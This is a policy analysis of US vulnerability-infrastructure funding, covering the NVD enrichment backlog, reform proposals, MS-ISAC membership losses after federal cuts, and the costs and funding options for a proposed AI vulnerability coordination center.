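Under the new policy, a bug in a little-used tool for running AI models can still get a CVE identifier, but NIST may never list the affected products. NIST is now the only federal agency that produces those lists in the standard format. CISA started its own enrichment program in May 2024 but stopped producing the lists after seven months because they took so long.

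The agencies often duplicated each other's work on the tasks they both kept. The inspector general found at least 21,000 duplicated tasks, which cost NIST about $200,000. Both agencies used the same contractor.

#### Proposals for reform

On August 12, 2026, NIST asked the public how to modernize the NVD for AI, with responses due October 13. Its questions included whether today's identifiers, product names and severity scores are good enough (ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026)).

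The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, responded jointly with the Software Safety Institute. In *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek argue that AI-driven threats are outpacing traditional ways of managing vulnerabilities, and call for structural changes to the wider CVE system. Their 2025 report had already proposed a global catalog, paid for by many governments and other funders, to issue vulnerability identifiers. National or regional programs would separately handle services such as coordinating disclosure and warning local industries about attacks.

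Others have suggested changes to the NVD, though not necessarily in formal responses to NIST. *NIST Wants to Modernize the NVD* (2026), a guide for people planning to respond, argues that the redesign should include vulnerability disclosure. Karthik Swarnam of the security company ArmorCode wants the database to help defenders decide what to do first (Mitchell, *NIST seeks input to modernise vulnerability database*, 2026). Two months before NIST's request, ITIF's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for Growing Cyber Risks* (2026) called for newer infrastructure and better coordination between agencies.

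Better coordination would be fairly cheap and is needed to avoid duplicated work. But $200,000 over 20 months is small compared with the $3.8 million a year that CISA stopped paying, so efficiency alone probably wouldn't have prevented the backlog.

### MS-ISAC after federal funding

For about 20 years, federal money let state and local governments join MS-ISAC for free. In March 2025 the government announced a $10 million cut, according to Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025). The Center for Internet Security (CIS), the nonprofit that runs MS-ISAC, spent more than $1 million of its own money each month to keep the affected services going (Infosecurity Magazine's *US Cuts Federal Funding for MS-ISAC Cybersecurity Program*). The remaining federal support ended on September 30, and MS-ISAC began charging for membership.

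In a letter published by Senate Democrats (2026), Senator Chuck Schumer complained that the Department of Homeland Security had suspended funding that Congress had mandated. If he is right, writing CISA's role in the CVE program into law might not fully protect that program either.

The effect on membership was large.

| | When federal funding ended | Mid-June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| States and territories | 56 | 23 |
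| All member organizations | 18,574 | 5,618 |

These figures, from Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026), amount to a loss of about 70 percent. The loss includes nonpaying members that used few of CIS's services, which CIS removed first. CIS says statewide memberships make more than 25,000 local governments eligible (Center for Internet Security's *Standing Strong Together*), but only 2,895 organizations had joined that way by June.

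MS-ISAC's lowest fee is $1,495 a year, for members with budgets under $25 million. States had often passed their budgets before they knew about the fees. Washington State left because of a deficit, and its departure affected nearly 500 local organizations. Kentucky decided that membership wasn't worth the price. Connecticut paid but wasn't sure it could keep paying.

The effect on services is less clear. CIS cut staff and replaced some personal help with automation, such as a self-guided tour for new members. MS-ISAC still collects data from about 400,000 devices and nearly 1,100 intrusion sensors, slightly fewer than before. John Gilligan, who runs CIS, told Cybersecurity Dive that the quality of the threat information hadn't fallen.

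Requests for MS-ISAC and federal agencies to produce intelligence jointly have almost stopped since early 2025, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI*. CISA promised a new way of supporting local governments, but one of its employees told Cybersecurity Dive that it had "nothing new" to offer in the near future. No public data appears to show whether former members have suffered more attacks.

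### What an AI center might cost

The published figures give a rough idea of scale, although they don't all measure the same thing.

| Body | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | $57.8 million | CISA's whole contract with MITRE up to March 2026 |
| NVD | About $7.6 million | One year's funding, based on CISA having paid half |
| MS-ISAC | $10 million | The federal cut announced in March 2025 |
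| MS-ISAC | About $12 million a year | The rate at which CIS spent its own money in 2025 |

The CVE figure is a contract total, not an annual budget. The contract also pays for other databases, according to CyberScoop's *CISA reverses course, extends MITRE CVE contract*. But the figure leaves out much of the work, because more than 530 organizations, most of them software companies, can issue CVE identifiers and pay their own staff to do it.

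An AI center would probably receive far fewer reports than the NVD but spend much more on each one. NIST's duplicated tasks cost less than $10 each in analysts' time, because an analyst mostly reads public information and fills in a field. Someone checking a jailbreak has to run it repeatedly on many models, contact every affected developer and test again after each developer makes a change.

A center with 20 staff, each costing $200,000 a year including overheads, would need $4 million a year before paying for any computing. These figures are illustrative, but a modest center would probably cost less than the NVD did in 2023. A center that kept analysts on duty around the clock, as MS-ISAC does, would cost more.

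### Four ways to pay

Shared vulnerability information is a public good because one company's use of it doesn't leave less for others. Leiserson and colleagues point out that a company that pays for a shared vulnerability catalog also subsidizes its competitors, so each company has a reason to let the others pay. An AI center could get around this problem in several ways, each with drawbacks.

#### A government contract

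Government funding is best for access because it lets anyone use CVE and the NVD for free. About 300,000 people used the NVD in one month in early 2026. A student who has found a jailbreak and a startup that builds on Llama could both use an AI center funded this way.

The evidence on continuity is mixed. CVE has run on federal money for more than 25 years, longer than many companies last. But CISA has funded all three bodies and also sponsors CERT/CC, so trouble at that one agency can hurt several services at once. An AI center with a CISA contract would be exposed to the same risk.

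Some Europeans don't want to rely on a catalog funded through a single US contract, and people have reportedly discussed changing an EU law to refer to a European identifier instead (CSO Online). Developers such as Mistral AI and DeepSeek might have similar doubts about sending details of unfixed flaws to a center that answers to the US government.

#### Member fees

CIS argues that fees protect MS-ISAC from future federal cuts (Center for Internet Security's *Advancing Collective Cyber Defense Across the SLTT Community*). This is partly true, because no single member can now close the center by leaving. But its members also depend on government budgets, and Washington State's departure shows that a deficit can still cause hundreds of organizations to leave at once.

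Membership fees severely reduced access to MS-ISAC, but AI developers can afford much more than a small town can. If the eight companies in CERT/CC's 2025 jailbreak notice equally shared the $4 million budget of a coordination center, each would pay $500,000. If members instead paid MS-ISAC's lowest fee, the center would need about 2,700 of them. Large developers are therefore the easier source of money, while small companies that build on their models would be the most likely to drop out if they had to pay.

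Relying on developers for funding would make the center less independent, since it would handle flaws in their products. MS-ISAC's members, by contrast, mainly want accurate warnings about attacks on themselves. For CVE, Leiserson and colleagues similarly see less conflict of interest in money from companies that use the catalog than in money from companies that sell the software whose flaws it lists. An AI center would have less of a conflict if banks and hospitals paid part of the cost, because they have no reason to hide a flaw in another organization's model.

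A center could also charge for meetings and detailed analysis but still notify any developer whose model has a flaw, whether or not that developer pays.

#### Philanthropy

None of the three bodies has relied mainly on donations, so the evidence on donor funding is indirect. Leiserson and colleagues consider government and philanthropy more natural funders of a public good than industry. A donor can keep a service free for everyone, including people in countries that the US government might exclude.

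Philanthropy may be better suited to starting a center, or to paying for a trial, than to staffing it for a decade. CIS's own subsidy, which worked a bit like a donation, kept MS-ISAC open while members looked for money, but CIS couldn't continue it at that rate. Small grants and donations have supported AVID's parent organization but haven't given it a large permanent staff.

Donors can also have interests of their own. Money from a foundation whose wealth came from an AI company's shares would raise many of the same doubts as money from the company itself.

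#### Selling data or services

CISA insists that CVE data remain free and opposes privatizing the program, SecurityWeek reports. This makes sense for identifiers, which are useful only if everyone can look them up. Companies already sell products built on the free records, so there is a market for analysis of them.

When the NVD does not enrich records on time, its users have to analyze flaws themselves or turn to other sources, including commercial products, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General. A body that sold such products would have a reason to let its free service decline. Mozilla's 0DIN, which sells early access to unpublished flaws, has a similar conflict of interest.

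It is safer for a shared security body to charge for services than for information about flaws. CIS planned to charge separately for services outside MS-ISAC's core work, according to Help Net Security's *CISA says it will fill the gap* (2025). An AI center could test a company's product for a fee and still send every warning for free. It would have to keep its testing business separate from its warnings, so that paying customers couldn't influence how it rated the flaws in their products.

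#### Several funders and a reserve

Leiserson and colleagues favor mixed funding, with several governments providing much of the money. They would accept contributions from industry as long as no company paid too large a share and the money didn't depend on the catalog's decisions. They also suggest linking governments' dues to seats on the board, so that other countries that pay would also have a say.

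A mix of funders doesn't guarantee continuity, though. Two agencies paid for the NVD, and it was in serious trouble when one of them stopped. A center with eight equal funders would lose an eighth of its budget if one left, which it could more easily survive.

An AI coordination center would also need savings. CVE had none, and MITRE had only a day or so between its public warning and the end of its contract. CIS had enough money to give MS-ISAC's members about six months to prepare for fees. A center that costs $4 million a year would need a reserve of about $2 million to cover the same period.
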